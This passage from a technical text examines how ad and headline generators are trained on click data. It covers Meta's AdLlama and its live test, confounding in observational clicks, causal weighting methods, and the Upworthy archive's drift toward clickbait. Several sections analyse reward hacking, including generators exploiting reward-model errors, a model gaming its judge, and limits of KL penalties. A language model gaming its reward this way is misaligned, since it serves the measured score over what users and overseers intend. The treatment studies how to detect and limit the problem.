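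Jiang and colleagues argue that a CTR is a less noisy signal than a few annotators' opinions, because thousands of people see each ad. That depends on how much the texts' true CTRs differ. With only 2,000 impressions per text, a text whose true CTR is a tenth higher than another's would often get the lower measured CTR by chance, as in the library's example.

### Training the generator

The team used PPO to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model, starting from an improved version of the imitation model. During training, AdLlama rewrote ads from a collection of about 5.5 million human-written texts, and the reward model scored the rewrites.

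Early on, the generator tended to write texts that were too long. The team added a penalty for length to the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{length}(y)\big].$$

Length is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. In the exact solution, each additional token multiplies a text's probability by *e*^(−α/β). With invented values of α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, a text 100 tokens longer than another must score 0.1 higher to be equally favoured. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a text that scores 0.1 higher than another wins 52.5% of comparisons between them.

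The penalty applies equally to useful detail and padding, so a longer text that gets clicks because it mentions free delivery loses as much reward as an equally long text that repeats itself. The penalty also favors shorter texts no matter how short they already are, so a large α could push texts below 100 characters, where the reward model had no training data.

*RELATE*, from the Chinese search company Baidu, uses a target length range instead. It rewards text inside the range and penalizes text outside it. Cutting useful words from text already within the range earns no extra reward, but someone has to choose sensible limits.

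### Choosing when to stop

Controlling length did not prevent reward hacking. The reward model's scores kept rising during PPO, but the texts eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. The team therefore had to choose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the generator from partway through training. It based the choice on scores from a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and a small number of human judgments.

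The second reward model works as a check because its mistakes are partly different. Write the two models' scores as

$$r_1=q+b+e_1,\qquad r_2=q+b+e_2,$$

where *q* is the real quality of a text, *b* is an error that both models share, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are errors from the particular pairs each one saw. PPO raises *r*₁ by any available route. If it improves *q*, then *r*₂ rises too. If it exploits *e*₁, then *r*₂ stays flat or falls, which is the signal to stop. Since PPO never trains on *r*₂, it has no direct way to exploit *e*₂.

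*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes later work at Meta in which a language model repeatedly revised ad texts, guided by one reward model's rankings. A second reward model, trained on separate experiments, scored the same texts.

| Rounds of revision | Gain in score, guiding model | Gain in score, second model |
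|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 |

Two rounds would have seemed best from the guiding model's scores alone. By the second model's scores, one round was best, with a gain equivalent to winning about 59% of comparisons with the unrevised texts. After three rounds, the gain was equivalent to winning 54%.

A second reward model cannot detect the error *b* that it shares with the first. If misleading promises attract clicks throughout the data, both models will reward them. Human judges can catch some of these problems. They can easily spot repetition or a sentence about the wrong product, but they are less likely to notice that a fluent text exploits a quirk in the click data.

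### The test with advertisers

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly assigned 17,217 of them to AdLlama and the other 17,632 to the improved imitation model. The main outcome was each advertiser's CTR in Facebook's mobile feed. This covered all ads created during the test that aimed for an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase, whether or not the advertiser had used a suggestion.

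CTR was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (*p* = 0.03), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the test gives good evidence of a gain but only a rough estimate of its size. Total clicks rose, while the number of impressions did not change significantly.

The 6.7% comes from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier CTR, budget, industry and other characteristics. The raw CTRs were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%. The raw figures give the most weight to advertisers with the most impressions, so a few large advertisers with unusually good or bad ads can shift them a lot. The adjustment removes some of that variation, so 6.7% is the better estimate.

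The interval is wide because Meta randomised advertisers, not impressions, and the results of one advertiser's ads are correlated. The paper also includes a regression that makes less allowance for this correlation. Its standard error is only a quarter as large, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could also explain the increase in clicks. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so giving it more versions could raise CTR even if the average text were no better.

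This effect is probably small. If τ is 10%, individual texts for the same ad have a standard deviation of about 7%. Even a delivery system that always found the best text would then gain only about 1% from choosing among five texts instead of four. Better texts, or better choices by advertisers, would have to account for most of the 6.7%.

### What the comparison covers

The control model had learned from rewrites by a larger language model and by human contractors, who followed instructions such as "make actionable". It had no click data, so the test measures what Meta gained by adding training on clicks to a model that imitated good advertising copy. The test doesn't compare AI with human writers, because both groups had an AI tool and could write their own texts.

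Meta's test also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was the best way to use the clicks. Meta could have fine-tuned the imitation model on the winning texts, or left it unchanged and used the reward model to pick the best of several drafts, but the test included neither alternative. At Alibaba, DPO raised CTR more than fine-tuning on winners did, which suggests that the method matters.

The paper describes the higher CTR as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but it does not report conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). The extra clicks could have come from people who were less likely to convert. A 6.3% fall in the share of clicks that lead to a conversion would cancel out a 6.7% rise in clicks.

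Jiang and colleagues used clicks because conversions are too rare. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, a text with 2,000 impressions would produce about one purchase. The chance error *s* would be around 130%, so even a perfect model would match the labels only slightly more often than a coin toss.

Baidu's team rewarded predicted conversions instead. In a live test, *RELATE* produced 9.19% more conversions per impression than Baidu's older production model. A fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning had already gained 5.25%, so the full method improved on that model by about 3.7%. The 3.7% gain is more comparable to Meta's result, which was measured against an imitation model.

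The Meta paper also leaves open whether ads across the platform became more alike. Each advertiser used more versions, but the suggestions all came from one model, which might offer thousands of shops the same kind of opening line. At Baidu, where the reward for conversions had made the texts less varied, the team penalised phrases that appeared too often in the generated ads, and the variety score rose from 0.211 to 0.894. Such a penalty needs data on many advertisers' texts, because repetition across ads can't be detected from a single text.

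Repetition may also hurt the advertiser. In Marketing Brew's *How advertisers are adjusting to Meta’s ad creative diversification best practices*, an agency's media director said that Meta's systems rank an ad lower if it shares a look or an opening with the advertiser's other ads. By that account, two copies of a video count as the same ad even if the text on them differs. A Meta spokesperson recommended varied ads but would not describe how the ranking models represent them.

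### Newer systems

AdLlama learned from one fixed set of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggested feeding the performance of generated ads back into training, so that the model could correct its mistakes and follow changing tastes. Baidu has built part of such a loop. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the descriptions under search ads. Its CTR prediction model trains on new data every day. If the model scores a phrase too highly, ads that use it will get fewer clicks than predicted, and the next updates can lower the score.

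This model predicts CTR directly, which worked less well at Meta. Training reduces this problem by comparing several descriptions for the same search and ad, which cancels any error that affects them all equally. Two other models check whether each description contains relevant knowledge and matches the advertiser's page, and they generate explanations of any faults, which the generator uses to revise the text. Faithfulness to the advertiser's page scored 0.872 with these explanations and 0.706 when the generator received only a pass or fail.

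Meta's follow-up system, described by Lee and colleagues, gives the reward model a smaller role. A language model writes five variations of a human text, and the reward model ranks them. The language model then analyses the ranking and writes five more. People review the highest-ranked texts from many runs, and a live test determines the winner. The reward model learns from randomised experiments, but the language model is not retrained.

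In the largest test, 5.1 million people received one of 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by AI. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. In two smaller tests, the best AI version led by 46.7% for push notifications and 36.2% for another email.

The typical AI version was no better than the average human one. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the human average, and at least two of those were human, so at most half of the AI versions did. The six best versions were all AI, but there were four times as many AI versions as human ones. If the source had made no difference, AI versions would still have taken all six top places about 24% of the time. However, a lead of 45% suggests that a few of them were exceptional.

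The reward model did not predict which AI versions would beat the best human email. Its top-ranked version finished 43rd, and it ranked the actual winner 19th. Lee and colleagues argue that the model only needs to help produce a list that contains strong candidates, and they note that its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human email. But a random ranking would do at least that well about 22% of the time. The reward model had already helped to select the AI versions, which may have left only differences that its scores could not capture.

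Every AI-written email among the 50 was produced using the reward model, so the live test can't separate the reward model's contribution from that of a capable language model with many attempts. A group of unranked AI texts would have made that comparison possible.

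## Learning from clicks when users were not assigned at random

Each of Meta's 7 million training pairs contains two texts for one ad and their click-through rates, as an A/B test would, but Facebook's system selected the text for each viewer to get clicks instead of assigning texts at random. Many companies have far more data of this kind than data from randomised tests. A reward model can learn from it, but part of what the model learns will reflect who saw a text, or when, instead of the wording. Collecting more views reduces random error but not this bias.

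### Different texts for different people

Advertising platforms predict which users will respond to an ad and show it mainly to them, even during the A/B tests they offer to advertisers. The platform randomly splits users into those who may see ad A and those who may see ad B, but its targeting algorithm then picks who sees the ad within each group. The two ads therefore reach different mixes of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2024) call divergent delivery in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

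In a 2018 test of recruitment ads for the City of Detroit, Facebook showed different ads to different mixes of men and women, even though every ad had the same target audience of people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer. That gap is modest, but gender is one of the few traits Facebook reports to advertisers, and its algorithm uses many more, so the audiences may also have differed in ways advertisers can't see.

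Suppose the library uses two texts to advertise its book sale on such a platform. Text A is better for everyone, but the platform shows text B mostly to regular readers, who click more on anything about books.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| CTR among regular readers | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CTR among other people | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Regular readers as a share of viewers | 20% | 60% |
| Overall CTR | 2.8% | 3.6% |

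If both texts had been shown to the same mix of readers, with 40% regular readers, A would have had a CTR of 3.6% and B 2.9%. In the actual comparison, B gets the higher CTR about 93% of the time with 2,000 views per text and practically always with 20,000, so a significance test would only make the library more confident in the wrong label.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Braun and Schwartz show that such reversals happen only when two ads are similar in quality, the groups differ a lot in how readily they respond, and the weaker ad reaches more of the responsive group. Pairs of rewordings are usually similar in quality. The library could correct the comparison if it had separate CTRs for regular readers and everyone else, but platforms don't reveal the groups their algorithms use.

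Whether divergent delivery is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, call it intentional, because an advertiser wants to know how each ad will do with Meta's targeting switched on. A reward model, however, is used to score other texts. If a generator learns to write everything in the style of text B, the number of regular readers stays the same, so the clicks that text B got by reaching them will not increase.

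Burtch and colleagues compared the people who saw each version in 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on Meta. They found significant differences in 25% of their comparisons, against the 5% expected from random assignment. Many of these tests deliberately gave the versions different audiences or budgets. Among 46,912 tests with the same audience, budget and bidding, the imbalance was smaller but remained. It was worst when advertisers asked Meta to find people likely to convert, where 14.4% of the differences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with 5.1% when they asked only for awareness.

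Stricter settings may remove most of the problem. Burtch and colleagues looked for awareness tests that had identical settings, one still image per version and about one view per person. Only three of the original tests qualified, and a search of the previous two years found 17 more. Neither group showed clear imbalance, nor did a test that one of the researchers set up the same way.

Braun and Schwartz doubt that an outsider could confirm such a result, since groups with equal shares of women may still differ in hidden ways. Burtch and colleagues could check more than outsiders can, because they had 72 numbers that summarise each user in Meta's ad system. These are much better evidence than age and gender, although they come from few tests and four of the five researchers work for Meta. Burtch and colleagues advise advertisers to distrust a test if the *t*-statistic for any age or gender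 difference exceeds 1.5, but say that passing this check does not guarantee balance.

### Traffic that follows the early leader

Even with identical audiences, a platform can distort the comparison by moving traffic to whichever version is ahead. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that the measured averages then tend to be too low, for good and bad versions alike. A version that starts with bad luck gets few further views, so its average stays low, whereas a lucky start brings more views, which pull the average back towards the truth. The proof covers common bandit algorithms, including one that always shows the current leader.

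Their smallest example has three views. The platform shows each version once and gives the third view to the leader, or to version 1 if they are tied. With μ₁ and μ₂ for the true CTRs, the average errors are

$$\text{bias}_1=-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2,\qquad \text{bias}_2=-\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

If both versions have a true CTR of 50%, both measured CTRs average 43.75%. If both have a true CTR of 3%, version 1's measured CTR averages 2.96% and version 2's only 1.59%, because almost every comparison at this CTR starts with a tie and version 2 loses ties.

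Larger tests can also produce wrong labels this way. Suppose two versions have true CTRs of 3.0% and 3.3%, and the test has 10,000 views in total. If each version gets half the views, the worse one has the higher measured CTR about 20% of the time. If the platform instead shows each version 500 times and gives the other 9,000 views to whichever has the higher CTR so far, this rises to about 36%, because the other version's CTR is still estimated from only 500 views.

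Less greedy algorithms distort the estimates less. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, an algorithm that keeps returning to uncertain options soon measured the best one accurately but continued to underestimate the others. A label that records only the winner would usually still be correct, but a method that also uses the size of the lead, as Alibaba's weights do, would use leads that are too large.

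Nie and colleagues developed a statistical correction for how the algorithm selected its data. A simpler approach is to keep a small share of traffic evenly split throughout and take the labels only from that share.

### What this means for Meta's pairs

Both problems could affect the data behind AdLlama. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* says the source tool "automatically tests and optimizes" an advertiser's texts to find the most engaging one. MarTech's report on the tool's launch, *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, says that Facebook serves the combination it expects to do best and that the tool is separate from Facebook's A/B testing feature. Facebook's choice may also depend on the viewer. Jon Loomer's blog post for advertisers, *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?*, quotes a claim in Meta's interface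 that more texts help "personalize your ad for each person who sees it".

None of these sources explains how the tool divides impressions, whether it shows the texts equally often at first, or how much its choice depends on the viewer. The figures from Burtch and colleagues can't answer these questions because they come from a different tool, Meta's A/B testing tool, which at least randomizes who is eligible to see each version.

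Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR between two texts to the wording, because the image, title and targeting criteria are the same. But the Detroit ads also shared targeting criteria and still reached different people. The minimum of 2,000 impressions probably removes many texts that the tool stopped showing early, and it favours texts that started well, whether through quality or luck.

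Meta randomly assigned advertisers to the two generators, so bias in the training pairs does not invalidate AdLlama's measured 6.7% gain in CTR. The biased labels evidently still contained useful information. But Facebook's targeting also delivered the ads in that test, so part of the gain could come from texts that were easier to match with keen viewers. Meta could check this by testing its reward model on pairs of texts that had reached the same audience. If accuracy were much lower on these pairs, the model had probably learned from differences in delivery as well as in writing.

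### Season, price and other outside causes

Old records often contain only one version of each text, so engineers have to compare texts that ran at different times or for different products. A library's December emails may mention gifts and get many clicks because people are looking for presents. A model trained on them could recommend the word "gift" in July. The season here is a confounder, an outside cause that affects both the text and the response. In Loghmani's example, cheap homes on Airbnb get more bookings and more often have "affordable" in the title, so a model may learn to call a luxury villa affordable.

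DPO can amplify a feature that is only weakly linked to winning. In Loghmani's experiment with "Happy Monday!", 1,845 training pairs contained exactly one Monday answer, and the Monday answer won in 958 of them, or 52%. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about one time in ten. DPO still made the model write "Happy" far more often than imitation training had.

Pairs of texts that ran at the same time for the same item avoid this problem. Without such pairs, engineers can weight some outcomes more than others or try to subtract the effect of the outside cause.

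### Weighting outcomes from a small experiment

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, work with single texts and readers' responses to them, without preference pairs. Let *g*(*x*) be the average response if everyone in the population read text *x*. The goal is a generator *f* whose texts have the highest average *g*:

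$$V(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P^f}\big[g(X)\big],$$

where *P*^*f*(*x*) is the probability that the generator writes *x*. Historical data give something different, the average response among the people who happened to read *x*.

A randomised experiment makes *V* measurable without running the new generator. If the experiment picks texts with known probabilities *P*^*R* and gives each to a random reader, the estimate is

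$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPW}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P^f(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\,Y_i,$$

where *Y*ᵢ is the response to text *X*ᵢ. The method, called causal preference optimisation (CPO), trains the generator to raise this estimate.

In the library's email test, subject lines A and B each had a probability of one half, and their CTRs were 2.9% and 3.4%. Suppose a new generator writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. Clicks on A get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and clicks on B get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The estimated CTR is ½(0.4 × 2.9% + 1.6 × 3.4%) = 3.3%, which is what this generator would get if the measured CTRs were exact.

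The estimate is correct on average if readers get their texts at random, the experiment's probabilities are known, and the generator never writes a text that the experiment could not have shown. The last assumption, known as overlap, is hard to meet with language models because they are trained to produce new texts. If the experiment drew from a fixed list, every new text violates it. Lin and colleagues consider the assumption unlikely to cause trouble in practice. In their experiments, they estimated *P*^*R* with a language model fine-tuned on the texts, which gives unseen texts some probability too. But the probabilities are then only estimates, so the guarantee, which requires known probabilities, no longer strictly applies.

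The weights can also become extreme. If the new generator is 10% more likely than the estimated *P*^*R* to choose each word of a 50-word text, that text gets a weight of about 117. A few such texts can dominate the estimate.

The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, reduces this variance with an outcome model *ĝ*, which predicts the response to any text. A fixed language model *f*₀ writes *m* additional texts *X̃*, and the estimate becomes

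$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P^f(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{P^f(\tilde X_j)}{P^{f_0}(\tilde X_j)}\,\hat g(\tilde X_j).$$

The second sum is the predicted value of the generator's texts. The first corrects the predictions with data from the experiment. Suppose the library's outcome model, trained on old emails, predicts 4.0% for A and the correct 3.4% for B. For the same generator, the predictions alone give 0.2 × 4.0% + 0.8 × 3.4% = 3.52%. The experiment shows that the prediction for A is 1.1 points too high, which lowers the estimate by ½ × 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.22 points and brings it back to 3.3%.

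"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right on average if either *P*^*R* or *ĝ* is right, provided the language model *f*₀ can write whatever the generator writes. With a properly randomised experiment, *P*^*R* is known, so engineers can train *ĝ* on a large, confounded archive and use a small experiment to correct it. Variance falls if *ĝ* has some predictive power and *f*₀ writes many more texts than the experiment contains. Without an experiment, *ĝ* has to account for every confounder, and Lin and colleagues concede that nobody usually knows them all. To use Meta's pairs, the method would therefore also need some properly randomised impressions.

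Lin and colleagues tested CPO and DR-CPO on a 7-billion-parameter language model and used GPT-4 to judge the results. DR-CPO was better at writing less hateful comments than a generator trained on the outcome model alone. Plain CPO did best at persuading readers that the United States should support Hong Kong's protesters, probably because readers' responses were hard to predict and the outcome model added noise.

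Lin and colleagues then trained the outcome model on reversed responses, so that it preferred the least persuasive texts. The generator that relied on this model alone became significantly worse. DR-CPO improved, and they could not explain why.

GPT-4 agreed with human judges slightly more than the judges agreed with one another (0.22 versus 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but both figures are low. The responses came from paid annotators and survey participants, so the method's performance on a platform's click data is unknown.

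### Subtracting known causes

Loghmani used Upworthy's headline tests, which recorded a click-through rate (CTR) for every version, to study how much a company loses by having only historical data. Loghmani trained one set of models on 24,842 pairs of headlines whose CTRs differed significantly. Other models learned to predict the CTRs of 8,499 headlines, one picked at random from each training test to imitate a historical log.

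Both kinds of model then ranked headlines in held-out A/B tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the largest model scored 0.82 with experimental data and 0.74 with historical data. Historical data are therefore useful, but the gap does not isolate the value of randomisation, because the historical models also had fewer headlines and a different training task. Real logs may be worse than this simulated one, which kept headlines at random. In a real log, an editor would have chosen them, perhaps giving the biggest stories the most dramatic wording.

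Loghmani also found that historical validation data and A/B tests gave different best values for regularisation, a setting that limits how closely a model fits its training data. The best strength was 18,000 on the historical data but 50,000 on the A/B tests. The validation headlines had the same monthly ups and downs in CTR as the training headlines, so a model that had learned this monthly pattern looked better than it was. A company with a few real A/B tests might do well to save them for choosing such settings.

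Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum,

$$y=g(\text{text, features})+h(C)+\varepsilon,$$

where *C* is a measured confounder and ε is chance error. Engineers estimate *h*, subtract it from the outcome and train the reward model on what remains.

Loghmani tested this in a simulation with sports headlines, in which a headline's performance was *s* + 0.1*p* plus noise. The variable *s* is how positive the headline is, which the generator should learn to increase, and *p* is the popularity of the team. In one scenario, popularity did not depend on sentiment. In the other, it included the term −10.5*s*, so more popular teams tended to have more negative headlines. Performance then contains *s* − 1.05*s* = −0.05*s*, so positive headlines appear to do slightly worse even though being positive improves their performance.

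Ordinary regression would misjudge the effect of popularity in the second scenario because popularity and sentiment move together. Loghmani therefore used an instrumental variable, which changes the confounder (popularity) but has no other connection with the outcome.

| What the reward model learned from | Average sentiment, popularity independent | Average sentiment, popularity tied to sentiment |
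|---|---|---|
| No reward model, imitation only | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Raw performance | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Raw performance, with popularity as an input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| Performance corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The generator trained on raw performance also mentioned popular East Coast teams about twice as often as the imitation model did. With the correction, it mentioned them slightly less often.

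The simulation suits the method well because it has only one confounder, which Loghmani measured, and the confounder's effect is additive. Loghmani did not use the correction on the Upworthy data, where nobody knows how much of the monthly variation is confounding. If CTR rose in March because better editors joined, subtracting the March effect would remove some of the skill that the model should learn.

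### What random assignment leaves open

Even with perfect randomisation, we have to assume that one person's response does not depend on what other people saw, as Lin and colleagues do explicitly. This assumption fails when users interact. If a lively subject line brings more neighbours into a Nextdoor discussion, the discussion becomes more attractive to people who got the dull line, and the test understates the difference between the two lines. Competition makes a test overstate the difference. A better product title may take clicks from neighbouring products, and that gain disappears once every product has a better title. This may be one reason why Alibaba's CTR gain was much smaller on full traffic than in its test. Assigning whole neighbourhoods or markets to one version reduces these effects, but it leaves fewer independent groups to compare, which makes the labels noisier.

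Novelty can also distort test results by raising clicks temporarily. Suppose an unusual subject-line style gets a CTR of 4.0% in its first week and 3.0% afterwards, while the familiar style always gets 3.3%. The unusual style wins a one-week test but averages only 3.1% over eight weeks. Training a generator makes this worse because the generator uses the winning style everywhere, so readers tire of it sooner. Engineers can detect the effect by keeping some tests running and checking whether the lead shrinks.

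Finally, a result holds only for the mix of people in the test. Braun and Schwartz give an example with two user types, "Poets" and "Quants". An ad built around words raises the response by 15 points among Poets and 27 among Quants, while an ad built around numbers raises it by 5 and 33. If both ads reach the same audience and 40% of it are Quants, the words ad leads by 3.6 points. At 57% Quants the lead falls to 0.9, and above 62.5% the numbers ad wins. Although each comparison is fair, a reward model trained without information about the audience would receive contradictory labels for the same two texts.

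## Upworthy headlines and the drift to clickbait

Upworthy, the American news site whose headline tests Loghmani used, compared several versions of every article preview it published. The records are public, so researchers have used them to study how training on click data changes a language model. In one experiment, fine-tuning on tested headlines raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%.

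### The archive

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 versions, 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. For each article, editors put together several "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a line of text. The website picked one package at random for each browser session and ran only one test at a time. Because the images could differ, a fair comparison of headlines has to use packages with the same image. The archive gives each image a number, which makes this possible, but it does not contain the images themselves.

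The labels are noisy because each headline gets few clicks. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) selected 3,603 paired tests and found a median of 3,178 views per version (*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*). At the archive's average CTR of 1.5%, a version with that many views gets about 48 clicks. With that many views per version, a headline whose true CTR is a tenth higher than its rival's would still get the lower measured CTR about 32% of the time.

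Upworthy's editors added to the noise by watching the results come in and stopping each test when they were satisfied, which produces extra false winners. The "significance" figure on their dashboard compared a package with packages from earlier tests, using a formula that engineers kept changing. Some packages also sat at the bottom of the page, where many visitors never saw them, which lowered the CTR of every version in those tests and left fewer clicks to compare.

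### A fault in the randomisation

In 2023, a researcher noticed that the versions in some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of views. Matias, Munger and colleagues investigated and published a correction in December 2024. They believe 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, were not properly randomised, and they advise researchers studying cause and effect to leave out all data from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014.

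The fault probably came from a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. Upworthy's software still chose versions at random, but the cache seems to have stored one version and shown it to everybody until the copy expired, then stored another. This could bias the comparison because Upworthy's audience changed quickly. If a celebrity's fans arrived for an hour to read a popular article, a proper test would have divided them between the versions, but during the faulty period one version could get nearly all of them.

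Seven research teams repeated their published analyses without the suspect tests, and Matias (2024) reports that no finding changed materially. A result averaged over some 25,000 tests can hold even if a few thousand are faulty. A reward model also learns from many tests at once, so the faulty ones probably reduce its accuracy somewhat without introducing serious errors. Still, there is little reason to keep them in the training data, since the archive now marks them.

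### How one word takes over

Upworthy's style was controversial long before anyone trained a language model on it. In March 2015 its co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer posts in that style.

The 43.7% figure comes from Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, who fine-tuned a language model on 23,437 tested headlines in *From What Works to Why It Works*. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the headlines more hyperbolic and narrowed their vocabulary. The study's figures have changed between versions, and those given here are from the newest; the December 2025 version was titled *Why it Works*. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the work, reported that DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common and nearly eliminated words outside the 500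 most frequent.

DPO's exact solution shows how a modest advantage can have such a large effect. Suppose the learned reward gives a headline δ extra points for containing "shocking", and the word is otherwise unrelated to the headline's score. Let *w* be the share of comparisons that a headline with the word wins against an equally good one without it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, *e*^δ equals *w*/(1 − *w*). The exact solution multiplies each headline's probability by *e*^(*r*/β), so the odds that a generated headline contains the word become

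$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}}=\text{odds}_{\text{before}}\times e^{\delta/\beta}=\text{odds}_{\text{before}}\times\Big(\frac{w}{1-w}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1, the formula raises the word's winning odds to the tenth power. The table starts from a share of 0.7%.

| Win rate of headlines with the word | Share after training, β = 0.1 | Share after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
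| 55% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 29% | 1.6% |
| 65% | 77% | 2.4% |

Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds by about 110. At β = 0.1, a win rate of 61.5% is enough to produce that increase. That is a real advantage, but it hardly justifies putting the word in nearly half of all headlines. Real training can stop short of the exact solution or miss it in other ways, so the formula shows only that the increase could happen without a strange malfunction.

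A single word like "shocking" is also unusually easy for a reward model to learn. It fits almost any story, and each time a headline containing it wins, the model is pushed further towards favouring it, so the effects add up. A headline might instead win because it mentions the one surprising fact in its article, but that fact is different in every article, so the model has to learn how to find it.

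Chance can produce the advantage in the first place. If a word makes no difference to clicks and appears in exactly one headline in each of 40 training pairs, the headline with the word will still win at least 61.5% of those pairs about 8% of the time. Among 1,000 such words, about 80 would look at least as useful as "shocking" does in this example, but hardly any would if each word appeared in 400 pairs.

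### Why a stronger penalty is not enough

Raising β limits the drift to clickbait, as the second column of results in the table shows, but it also holds back every other change, including the good ones. If headlines that name the person at the centre of the story also start at 0.7% and win 60% of their comparisons, β = 0.5 will limit them to 1.6% too.

The KL divergence has no way of telling these changes apart. Moving "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, while leaving everything else about the headlines alone, adds

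$$0.437\log\frac{0.437}{0.007}+0.563\log\frac{0.563}{0.993}\approx1.49$$

to the divergence. Making the same change to the share of headlines that name a person adds exactly the same amount. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but has no influence on the direction, which depends on the reward.

Experiments on other tasks fit this account. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried a range of penalties on a small model that writes summaries. Stronger penalties kept the policy closer to the reference model but also stopped it from finding better summaries. A method that suppressed updates only where the reward model seemed unreliable did better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the language model that graded it, and varying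 the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference. A large enough weight must stop this, since the policy would then hardly change.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general limit for training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose the checker accepts two kinds of answer, but only one kind is really correct. The training record would look identical if the other kind were the correct one. So no adjustment based on that record alone, including a penalty, is guaranteed to reduce the bad answers without also reducing the good ones. Click data have the same limitation, because the counts would be the same whether editors considered "shocking" lively or tacky. The paper gets the missing information from audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of accepted answers is really correct. Editors could similarly read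 a sample of high-scoring headlines and mark those they would be ashamed to publish.

It is unclear whether the drift to "shocking" is reward hacking. If the word's advantage in the test data is due to chance, the model is exploiting an error in the learned reward. If readers do click more on headlines with the word, the reward predicts clicks correctly, and the mistake was to treat clicks as the whole goal. More test data would correct the first problem but reinforce the second. Both may contribute, and no live test has measured how much the word itself changes clicks.

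### Training with hypotheses

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou tried to influence the direction by telling the model why headlines win. They call this knowledge-guided alignment, and it has four steps:

1. A reasoning model reads small batches of preference pairs and proposes hypotheses about why the winners won. One might be that a headline does better when it withholds a detail that readers want to know (a curiosity gap), or when it is built around a person.
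2. The researchers test each hypothesis by its effect on the quality of generated headlines across all the training data.
3. A search over combinations picks the set that works best together.
4. This set, called *K*, becomes part of the information on which the fine-tuning is conditioned.

The second step is essential because a language model can generate an explanation for any result, including a meaningless one. Sudhir's slides show two headlines for an article on the death penalty. One stated a cost of $3 million and got 19 clicks from 3,017 views. The other ended with the teaser "But This?" and got 26 clicks from 2,974 views. Sudhir attributes the 38% higher CTR to framing, but two equally good headlines would differ by at least this much by chance about 27% of the time. A reasoning model could easily produce a persuasive theory of why the teaser won anyway.

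Language models also mispredict what people click on. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each of 2,892 later Upworthy tests, after dropping the period with faulty randomisation. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model which headline it would click, and it chose the winner 53.7% of the time. It favoured headlines with question marks, which lost more often than they won. After training on clicks, the same model was right 86.5% of the time and no longer had this bias. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5, without such training, was right 72.1% of the time.

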